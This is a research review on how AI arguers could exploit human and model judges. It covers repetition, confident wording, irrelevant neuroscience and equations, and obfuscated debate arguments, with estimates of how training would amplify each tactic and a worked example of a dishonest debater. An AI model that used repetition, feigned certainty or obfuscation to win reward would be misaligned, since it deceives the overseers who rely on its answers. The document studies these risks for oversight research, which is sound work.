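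Knowing the subject does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. The meta-analysis did not code subject knowledge, but repetition raised belief in climate-sceptical claims even among people who accept climate science. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) found that repetition also made highly implausible statements seem truer, although Ye and colleagues cite other experiments in which it did not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones. Koch and Zerback's slogans became more credible only to people who already knew something about the topic.

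In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the meta-analysis, reviewers note that the effect is larger when people judge a mix of repeated and new claims than when they judge only repeated ones. A likely reason is that a familiar claim feels easy only beside an unfamiliar one. The effect averaged 0.17 in designs where each group saw only one sort of claim and 0.38 in the rest, but the former contributed just five effect sizes, too few to settle the matter. If the reviewers are right, repetition should help more in a debate, where the judge may weigh a claim stated three times against a reply stated once, than in a consultancy where every claim is stated twice.

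### Judging truth from the first reading

The effect of repetition nearly disappears when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed this with two large online experiments in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In the first, 527 people read 60 statements about products from invented brands, some labelled "Advertising", some labelled "Study" and some unlabelled. After ten short sums, they rated the truth of those 60 statements and 60 new ones. They rated the repeated statements as truer, and the labels made no significant difference.

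The second experiment used 519 new participants and made one change, asking them to rate the truth of each statement on first reading as well as later. This time, the later ratings were about the same for repeated and new statements, even though the sample was large enough to reveal quite a small effect.

Bell and colleagues favour an explanation called truth-tagging. On this account, people who judge a statement store a "true" or "false" tag with it. When they see the statement again, they can sometimes recall the tag instead of relying on how easy the statement is to process. Consistent with this, advertising claims were still rated slightly lower at the test in the second experiment, though not in the first. Tags may also fade, since in an earlier experiment the illusory truth effect returned when the test took place a week later, even though people had judged the statements at the start.

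Judges can be susceptible even though judging is their job, because the participants in all these experiments judged truth in the second phase and that did not protect them. The effect depended on how they had first read the statement. A judge who weighs each claim as it arrives should behave like the people in Bell's second experiment, while one who skims the whole answer and then goes back to decide may behave more like those in the first. Raters in ordinary RLHF could be even more exposed, because their instructions may ask which answer is more helpful or better written. In the meta-analysis, the effect was still 0.42 after tasks unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting or funny a statement was.

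Knowledge may help protect a judge from the effect of repetition, but it does not seem to be strictly necessary. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites an experiment in which checking facts on first reading helped, at least when people had the knowledge to do it. Yet the effect also vanished for Bell's participants, who could know nothing about the invented brands. Judging a claim early does not ensure that the judgment is correct.

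### When it makes sense to trust a repeated claim

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that the tendency to believe repeated statements more is mostly sensible, because people usually tell the truth. In its formal model, this tendency makes beliefs more accurate when the source is credible but occasionally wrong.

Repetition should raise belief in a claim if the source is usually right and lower it if the source is usually wrong. As a simplified example, suppose a source is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question and makes its errors independently on each occasion. A listener who starts out undecided should put the odds that the claim is true at 4 to 1 (80%) after hearing it once and 16 to 1 (about 94%) after hearing it twice. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the probability should fall to 20% and then to about 6%.

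People adapt to some extent. In a preregistered experiment with 4,947 participants, the effect of repetition was much smaller when most of the statements were false than when most were true. Most people in the mostly false condition showed no effect, and the researchers found signs of a strategy of believing repeated statements less. But Bell and colleagues found no difference when they varied the share of advertising among the statements between 20% and 60%. Advertising is biased but often accurate, so people may adapt only when the falsehoods are plain.

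A trained arguer violates the assumption that errors are independent. If a model makes a claim in its opening paragraph and repeats it in its conclusion, the repetition would be there whether or not the claim was true, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A judge who treats the repetition as a second report becomes too confident in the claim. If the arguer is right on most questions, the judge also has few chances to unlearn this habit, which might make repetition more effective on the questions the arguer gets wrong.

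### Clear type, rhyme and plain words

If any source of ease made claims seem true, an arguer could write smoothly instead of repeating them. Mikell and Powell cite classic research in which people rated statements as truer when the type was clearer or the font easier to read. According to the meta-analysis, changes in colour contrast have had smaller effects than repetition, but this doesn't prove that visual ease is less persuasive, because the experiments did not ensure that both changes made statements easier to process by the same amount.

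A language model usually doesn't control the typeface or background colour, so these effects don't meet the requirement that the feature be part of what the model writes. It can write in rhyme, but a rhyming answer to most questions would look absurd. Headings and lists are a more practical way to make text easy to read, and raters like them, though ease of reading is only one possible reason.

Concrete wording has not reliably made claims seem truer. A 2010 study by Hansen and Wänke reported that people find concretely worded trivia truer than abstract versions. For example, "More tourists visit Paris than any other city" is more concrete than "Paris is the most popular city among tourists", although the two say nearly the same thing. Henderson's doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth* (2021), describes two preregistered attempts to reproduce the result, both planned with Hansen's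 help. Neither found an effect larger than the smallest that the researchers had decided would be of interest. Henderson concludes that there is reason to doubt other truth effects that depend on subtle changes. Rhyme and legible type are changes of that sort. The thesis treats the effect of repetition as robust.

The closest evidence on plain wording comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters prefer typical text. The fluency account would predict this, because typical wording is familiar. The result is also the best sign so far that fluent text earns reward, though it doesn't show that people believe such text more. Jargon's weaker appeal in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs seems to fit too. But a judge may sometimes defer to a text because it is hard to follow.

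Smooth wording should help a correct answer as much as an incorrect one, and teaching a model to write clearly is mostly good. But when the right answer needs several qualifications and the wrong one fits in a single sentence, a judge who trusts what reads easily will lean towards the wrong one. Telling judges to distrust whatever reads easily would be a poor remedy, because incoherent arguments are also hard to read, and judges would stop treating that difficulty as a useful warning.

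### Can one answer do it?

Repeating a claim is easy for a model that writes text, and far easier than finding a better argument. Repetition also makes claims seem truer on average for several kinds of material, though the effect is smaller for news headlines (*g* = 0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41). It is still unclear whether repetition within a text would affect a judge who reads it only once.

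The standard experiments don't test whether repeating a claim within a single answer makes it seem truer. Even when the test follows immediately, participants see the claim in two separate tasks, usually with dozens of other statements in between. In an ordinary answer, only a few paragraphs separate a claim from its restatement, and the reader can see the repetition. According to the meta-analysis, ease of processing loses its influence when people attribute it to something irrelevant, such as repetition, and they are more likely to notice that influence after a very short delay. A judge who notices the repetition may also mark the answer down as padded.

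Rewording the claim would make the repetition harder to spot, and in the meta-analysis, reworded statements gained at least as much perceived truth as exact copies. A model could therefore state its claim in the first sentence, then rephrase it in the body and again at the end. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find biasing passages in news, assumes that this works. Its codebook counts any claim that an article makes at least twice, in the same or different words, as a trigger for the illusory truth effect. But this is an instruction to annotators, so it isn't evidence of what readers come to believe.

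A debate over several rounds looks more like the standard experiment. A debater can make a claim in its opening and repeat it in its rebuttal and closing, with the opponent's speeches in between. But a debate judge knows from the start that one side is wrong, and so has good reason to ask whether each claim is true on first hearing it. The effect is therefore probably closer to 0.10 than to 0.37.

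Under the amplification formula, how much a trained arguer would use repetition depends heavily on the effect size. Suppose the judge chose between answers based on how true one claim seemed. With an effect of 0.37, an answer that repeated the claim would win about 60% of otherwise equal comparisons, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of answers that use repetition from 5% to about 78%. With an effect of 0.10, the share would rise to only about 14%, and the confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

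An arguer can also benefit from repetition that happened before the judge read the answer. People have already met a popular misconception many times. If that familiarity makes judges more inclined to accept it, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it higher. The arguer needs to state it only once, which fits the requirement for a single reading. Training seems more likely to exploit the effect this way than by making the arguer say everything twice. A chatbot's user might also come to believe a claim after hearing it every week, but training that scores each answer separately doesn't reward the model for repeating a claim across conversations.

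### Language models as judges

Researchers have tested whether language models rate a statement as truer when it is repeated within a single text. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first such experiment, on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that the company has since retired. The model gave repeated statements higher ratings for truth, but not for interest, importance or sentiment.

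*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) repeated the test on four small models. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement posted in every feed. In the same conversation, it then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by about one point in Gemma-3-4b and Qwen2.5-7B and by only 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, but had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important and more interesting, which looks like a general preference for familiar material.

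The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it doesn't show how much the repeats added to the effect of the first reading. The models could also comment on a post or reshare it, and a model that had endorsed a claim may have rated it as truer for that reason. The differences between models still matter, because an arguer is usually trained against only one.

Document-based question answering comes closer to a judge's task. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, together with web documents on both sides. Four models first answered from their own knowledge and then read up to ten documents that opposed their answer. Depending on the model, different documents changed the answer in 63 to 68% of cases, and paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70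 to 77%. Counting a restatement as independent support is the error that the 16-to-1 calculation describes. Among the answers that changed, though, the switch took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different documents or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, so a paraphrase was not more persuasive than a new document.

Repeating an assertion word for word seems to have a limited effect. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) gave a model a question followed by repeated copies of the same assertion, with no evidence or reasoning. The influence levelled off at a limit that depended on the question, and some answers hardly changed.

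Repetition can also influence a judge more than the credibility of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting claims about invented people, buildings and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Further training to resist this effect reduced the repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. A developer who uses a language model as the judge can measure and reduce this bias before training an arguer against that judge, which is much harder to do with a changing pool of human raters.

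## Do judges side with the speaker who sounds more certain?

Sounding certain takes even less work than repeating a claim, because a model only has to leave "I think" or "probably" out of a sentence it was going to write anyway. If judges trust the speaker who sounds more certain, an arguer can easily exploit that trust.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows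 more and is right more often.

### When confidence is a good guide

Judges can reasonably put more trust in a confident speaker if speakers are more confident when they are right. Suppose a speaker is right half the time and says "I'm sure" with 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. Hearing "I'm sure" should double the odds that the answer is right from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. If the speaker starts saying "I'm sure" every time, the phrase carries no information and the probability stays at 50%. A judge who keeps doubling the odds out of habit will trust the speaker too much.

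In people, the link between confidence and accuracy varies. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, cite studies in which it was positive, weak or absent. Feedback can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an officer might tell a witness who had hesitantly picked out a suspect that the choice was clearly right. The witness would then express more confidence the next time, and a jury might convict because of it. Training a language model on approval could have much the same effect.

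Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how well a model's expressions of certainty predict whether its answers are correct. They had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in each answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used the strongest phrases. The two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used. When the smaller Llama expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 49% of the time.

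### When the judge learns of an error

Confidence can backfire once people learn that the speaker was wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked students to judge the credibility of witnesses in made-up cases. In the second of two experiments, as The Psychologist describes it, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible, even though the mistake did not concern the accident.

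MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from later experiments, also with two opposing witnesses, that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the speaker's calibration, meaning how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Using that evidence seems to take some sophistication, since in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* adults discredited poorly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not.

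These results appear to conflict with Price and Stone's, since their students kept preferring an adviser who was plainly overconfident. Sah and colleagues suspected that overconfidence was harder to spot in Price and Stone's study. People easily notice a single exposed mistake, but it takes effort to work out from a list of probabilities that someone is overconfident. They tested this by varying confidence, accuracy and feedback independently.

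Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then suggested a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. Participants could then revise their guesses, and better guesses gave them a better chance of winning money. Confident advisers put the likelihood at 95% on average, and unconfident ones at 30%. For five photographs in a row, accurate advisers named the correct range, while inaccurate advisers suggested one two to four ranges away.

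In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Confidence raised the credibility rating of accurate advisers from 3.67 to 4.00 and lowered that of inaccurate advisers from 2.84 to 2.23. It did not significantly change how far people moved their guesses towards the advice.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants found out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice on average, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

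| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Participants | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a fee | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. Without feedback, people followed inaccurate advisers as much as accurate ones (0.79 and 0.77) and rated both groups as equally accurate.

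The middle row is perhaps the most worrying, because confidence made people less likely to look for the evidence that would have exposed it. People had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback on one photograph, and a perfect guess earned only two tickets. Those with an unconfident adviser bought feedback on an average of 1.58 of the five photographs, against 0.63 for those with a confident adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers moved them about twice as far as unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). These people had chosen not to check, though, so other differences between them and the buyers may contribute.

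Always sounding confident can benefit an adviser even when errors are reliably exposed. In the first experiment, confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 points and lowered an inaccurate one's by 0.61. If an adviser who is sometimes right gains and loses in proportion, always sounding confident raises the rating of anyone who is right more than about 65% of the time. In the free-feedback condition of the second experiment, the threshold is nearer 81%. These figures are rough because nobody in the study received a mixture of right and wrong advice, but they suggest that a model that is right nine times out of ten could keep its credibility while sounding equally sure of the tenth answer. It would do better still by hedging only when it is likely to be wrong, if it can tell, but it has a reason to do so only if the judge learns of its errors.

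### Hedges and intensifiers in written argument

An adviser who states a probability of 95% rather than 30% gives a very different message. Most writers express certainty through smaller choices, such as "always" instead of "usually", and these seem to matter much less. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, intense language had an average effect of practically zero.

*Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) reports a test in which 137 Dutch participants read an advertisement for a nasal spray. One version said that the spray would "always" help them breathe freely and was "absolutely" the best choice for the nose. The other used "in most cases" and "usually". The two versions did equally well on attitudes to the product, attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. Participants had first read a profile of the manufacturer. A good reputation made the advertisement considerably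 more persuasive, but it did not make the strong wording work better than the weak. Three earlier studies of advertising claims reviewed in the paper also found no difference between hedges and assurances of certainty.

With 137 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* was about 0.48 or more, so it could easily have missed a typical persuasion effect of 0.20. Advertising is also an odd place to test for a confidence heuristic, because readers expect a manufacturer to praise its own product and have little reason to treat "absolutely" as evidence of knowledge. The same paper cites a 1990 experiment in which extreme claims persuaded better when the company had a high reputation, and moderate claims persuaded better when it had a low one.

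A mock-trial study, *Expert witness confidence and juror personality*, found that jurors rated expert witnesses most credible when their confidence was moderate. An arguer that filled its answers with "undoubtedly" might therefore gain nothing.

### How sure an AI sounds

People usually have less reason to discount an AI system's certainty than an advertiser's. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with language models' answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to judge for themselves, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50 to 63% of the time.

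In the main comparison, 179 of them saw answers that began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each step up in stated certainty made people more confident that the answer was right. This held for all three models and for both multiple-choice and trivia questions. The Bayes factor for each step was above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none.

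Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the difference is probably just noise. So a model whose answer is wrong can gain trust both by sounding sure and by writing at length.

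Raters could spot more errors if the wording of an explanation reflected the probability the model assigned to its answer. Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.60. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's probability, people distinguished right from wrong answers better. They didn't answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. But a judge who only has to accept or reject an answer would benefit.

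Rathi and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs and showed them hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the beginning of a model's reply ("I think it's..."). Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They relied on confidently worded replies about 65% of the time. Hedges lowered reliance, though less in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers may read less doubt into hedges because they routinely hedge more.

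People tend to rely on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. An arguer would therefore probably learn to leave out expressions of doubt, and wouldn't need to add words like "definitely". Studies that compare only hedges with intensifiers may miss much of this effect. The advertising experiment, for example, had no version without either.

The most recent result, from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), is more modest. Roughly 210 people made decisions with advice from an AI system that expressed high or low certainty. They were more confident in their decisions when the system expressed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice came with either of two kinds of explanation or none made no difference. People can also feel confident in a decision without having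 followed the advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and a verdict depends on reliance.

### Do confident words explain why AI persuades?

Two large studies of persuasive AI counted words expressing conviction and reached different conclusions. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who was either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for successful persuasion. The experiment had 1,242 participants, with 354 quiz takers facing each kind of persuader.

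When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human persuader did. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% vs. 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% vs. 85.1%).

To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximisers such as "completely" and "totally", which express the extreme end of a scale. They then ran a mediation analysis to test whether Claude used a feature more than people did and whether chats with more of that feature had higher compliance. Both were true of maximisers. In a model with all the measured features, maximisers accounted for about 1.4 of the roughly 8 percentage points of Claude's advantage. Claude also hedged less than people, but hedging did not predict compliance. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 gave a similar result for maximisers,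 though DeepSeek used even more of them than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer models, too, were more persuasive than people, including champion debaters. But the models used fewer maximisers and boosters than the human persuaders, and also fewer hedges. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the models' advantage, which the researchers attribute mainly to the number of checkable claims in each conversation.

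Differences between the two tasks could explain part of the conflict. A quiz taker choosing between two answers mainly wants to know whether the persuader knows the right one, and certainty is a natural sign of that. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on British policy, where nobody can simply know the answer, and instructed their models to persuade by providing information. Claude's messages in the quiz were also short, totaling about 70 words per chat, so a single "definitely" could have more influence. A judge in a debate about a factual question is more like the quiz taker.

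If AI uses fewer maximisers than people do, as in the second study, these words can't explain why it wins, even if each one makes a message more convincing. Counting words is also a crude measure of confidence, because readers may take a text as entirely certain when it makes flat assertions without any maximisers, boosters or hedges.

Neither study randomly varied how certain the persuader sounded, so both are weak evidence about whether certainty persuades. People may, for example, write "definitely" more often when they have a good argument. Steyvers et al. and Sah et al. did vary certainty directly, and both found that greater certainty increased trust or influence when people could not check whether the speaker was right. I would therefore give their experiments more weight on whether certainty persuades. From Hackenburg et al., I take the narrower conclusion that emphatic vocabulary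 is not what makes current models persuasive.

Quiz takers also complied with Claude less often after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, but the decline was significant only where Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and Claude's repetitive phrasing may also have put people off. But the pattern resembles the one with the car-accident witnesses, and here people needed only their own knowledge to spot the error.

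### What training would reward

Confidence easily meets three of the four conditions for an exploitable effect. The words of the answer convey it, it works on a single reading, and leaving out a hedge is easier than finding the right answer to a hard question. Whether it meets the fourth condition, that the effect favours the same feature across many prompts, depends on whether the judge learns of errors.

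People who rate answers during an arguer's training are rarely told later that a confident answer was wrong. Their situation is close to Sah and colleagues' condition without feedback, in which confidence had its largest effect. A rater who could check the facts by taking extra time is closer to the condition with a fee for checking, in which people checked confident advisers less.

A model may learn little even when a rater catches one of its confident errors. In the experiments with witnesses and advisers, such an error damaged the speaker's reputation, which hurt the speaker in later judgments. Ordinary preference training scores each answer separately, and raters often don't know which model wrote it, so any distrust they carry over to the next pair applies equally to both answers. The model loses reward for a confident error only if the rater notices it in that answer.

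The experiment without feedback allows a rough estimate of how much training could reduce hedging. The effect on people's guesses corresponds to an *r* of about 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.41. Suppose the starting model hedges in 10% of its answers and the judge prefers unhedged answers this strongly. If the answers are otherwise equally good and $\beta = 0.1$, the amplification formula predicts that only about one answer in 4,000 would still contain a hedge after training. At the lower end of the interval, about 1.4% would. The true preference is probably weaker than the central estimate, because a change from 30% to 95% is much larger than the difference between a hedged sentence and a plain one. But training on even a weak preference would remove most hedges, including those that warned of real errors.

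Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion that this has already happened, and that models sound overconfident partly because they are trained on the preferences of people, who favor answers that sound certain, and partly because of the text they first learn from. In one debate experiment with a different judge, the critic learned a cruder form of the habit, which was to shout.

A developer could restore the missing penalty by checking some answers later and lowering the reward for confident ones that prove wrong. This works for mathematics or trivia, where someone can establish the right answer. It is much harder for questions the judge cannot settle, where a confident tone also has the most influence.

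## Do judges defer to arguments they cannot follow?

Judges who cannot settle a question often cannot follow the argument about it either. People sometimes take difficulty as a sign that the writer knows more than they do, and an arguer facing such a judge could gain by being obscure. But if ease of reading makes a claim seem true, difficulty should also make an argument less persuasive.

Whether a judge defers to a hard argument probably depends partly on knowledge, since someone who knows the subject can tell an empty technical sentence from a useful one. The source may matter too, because readers are more patient with a hard sentence from a professor than with one from a stranger. How the reader explains the difficulty may also matter, since people expect quantum mechanics to be hard to follow but don't expect that of a job application.

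### Long words

Some evidence against deference comes from experiments that the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006. He made texts harder to read without changing what they said, for example by replacing words in application essays with longer synonyms. Readers judged authors who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent. But when the difficulty had an obvious cause that was not the author's fault, such as a printer low on toner, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably. Readers' judgments therefore seem to depend as much on how they explain the difficulty as on the difficulty itself.

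Jargon also does little to help a hard-to-follow arguer persuade human judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that mainly the reward models overvalued it.

### Brain scans and equations

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and others asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which locates the effect in the brain but doesn't explain why it happens.

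The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 experts gave to bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it than without it. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise these results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

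Väth and colleagues then ran their own online version with 430 people, who ranged from those without a high-school diploma to neuroscience professors. Adding an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased. In their statistical model, replacing a restatement with a real explanation raised the log-odds of a higher rating by about 0.70. The irrelevant sentence raised them by about 1.0 for people without a high-school diploma and by 0.70 for people with only a diploma, who therefore gave it as much credit as a real explanation. Its effect reached zero just above the level of a science degree and was negative for neuroscientists. These values are approximate because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount from each of the six levels of expertise to the next.

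The choice of material also matters. Between 2008 and 2022, the same group tested the curse-of-knowledge example on 887 biology and biochemistry students. The brain-scan sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and hardly changed the bad one's rating.

Extra length does not explain the effect. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested 322 participants and found that longer explanations were more satisfying, but that neuroscience also increased satisfaction separately from length. In their second experiment, 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, much as raters compare two answers. They generally picked the good one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* notes an exception when only the bad explanation contained neuroscience.

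Difficulty does not explain the effect either. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that in a third experiment from the same series, jargon was unnecessary and any mention of the brain was enough to produce the effect. Readers could follow the sentence but overrated what it explained. This is deference to a prestigious science, or a taste for explanations in terms of smaller parts, so it is weak evidence of how people judge text they can't understand.

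*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) also found the effect, in four experiments with 385 students. A later meta-analysis, cited by Väth and colleagues, pooled 60 experiments with lay readers and found an average effect of *g* = 0.25, with a prediction interval from −0.22 to 0.72. With eight outliers removed, the effect was 0.28 on how satisfying, good or understandable an explanation seemed, but only 0.09 on whether people found it convincing. In one of the pooled studies, irrelevant neuroscience made people feel they understood the material much better (*d* = 0.94) but did not change their ability to spot a flaw in it.

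The difference between 0.28 and 0.09 matters a lot for training. Suppose an irrelevant scientific detail appears in 5% of answers before training, and $\beta = 0.1$. The amplification formula predicts that it will appear in about 55% of answers after training if judges reward satisfying explanations, and in about 13% if they reward only what convinces them. Ordinary RLHF is closer to rewarding satisfying explanations.

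Pictures of brains have even less effect than text. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications, with nearly 2,000 people, of a well-known study in which a brain image had made an article more credible. In the replications and the original study combined, the image added about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

An equation is a better test of deference to difficulty, because many readers cannot follow it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts. One was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about job seekers with criminal records. Eriksson randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper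 on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects.

The equation raised the rating by an average of 4.7 points out of 100, or roughly *d* = 0.22. It did not raise the rating among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology (−1.3 points). Those from the humanities and social sciences gave the abstract 6.6 extra points, and those from other fields, such as education, gave it 13.9. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as large among the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100.

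However, the added sentence also told readers that the researchers had developed a model, so someone who skipped the equation could reasonably have given them credit for the extra work. Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself protected the scientists, though that is the obvious explanation.

Some sentences impress people even though they have no technical content. In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and others studied how people respond to sentences that sound profound but consist of vague buzzwords. According to a summary by Väth and colleagues, people who reflected less and had weaker verbal and numerical skills were more likely to accept such statements. This finding shows who is susceptible, but not whether a judge who wants to know which answer is right would choose a vague one over a clear one.

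### Relying on the expert

Complexity may also change what a judge relies on. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the strength of the expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. As they had predicted, strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. Jurors who heard simpler testimony relied mainly on its content.

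That fits the two-route account of persuasion, but each version had only 13 or 14 jurors. A comparison between groups that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about *d* = 1.1, so the study is little help in estimating the size of this effect.

In this experiment, complexity helped the expert with strong credentials, but there is no sign that it helped experts in general. Other mock-jury research found that complex language made jurors rely more on an expert's pay and how often the expert testified, which can count against a witness. An arguer therefore gains from being hard to follow only if the judge relies instead on something that favours the arguer. A language model has no professorship, but it can cite authorities, and a judge may believe that it is usually right. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, testimony from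 an opposing expert only sometimes helps jurors see flaws in scientific evidence, so it is not a dependable remedy.

Language models can also stop checking when they act as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, critics agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged each solution. In two of the five model pairings, the judge checked the solution much less often after a critic responded, and merely summarised the critic's objections as testimony. Its verdicts were no more accurate than without the critic. But in these two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, so checking the critic's objections might not have helped much.

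### A flaw that nobody can find

A judge can accept a bad argument without any psychological bias. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules, for example by making debaters state separate claims, which left less room for evasion. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, although both know that the conclusion is wrong.

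Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography. Let $N$ be the product of two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long, and suppose the debaters disagree about whether $N$ is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the right answer. We only have to consider possible factors up to the square root of $N$, and exactly one prime factor lies in that range. A slightly adapted version of the debate goes like this:

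1. The dishonest debater says that $N$ is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the factor as far as anyone can tell, and claims that every range is empty. Nine of the ten claims are true.
2. The honest debater may contest one claim. It knows that one of them is false but would have to factor $N$ to find out which, so it guesses and has a one-in-ten chance of being right.
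3. The dishonest debater divides the contested range into ten smaller ranges and again claims that each is empty.
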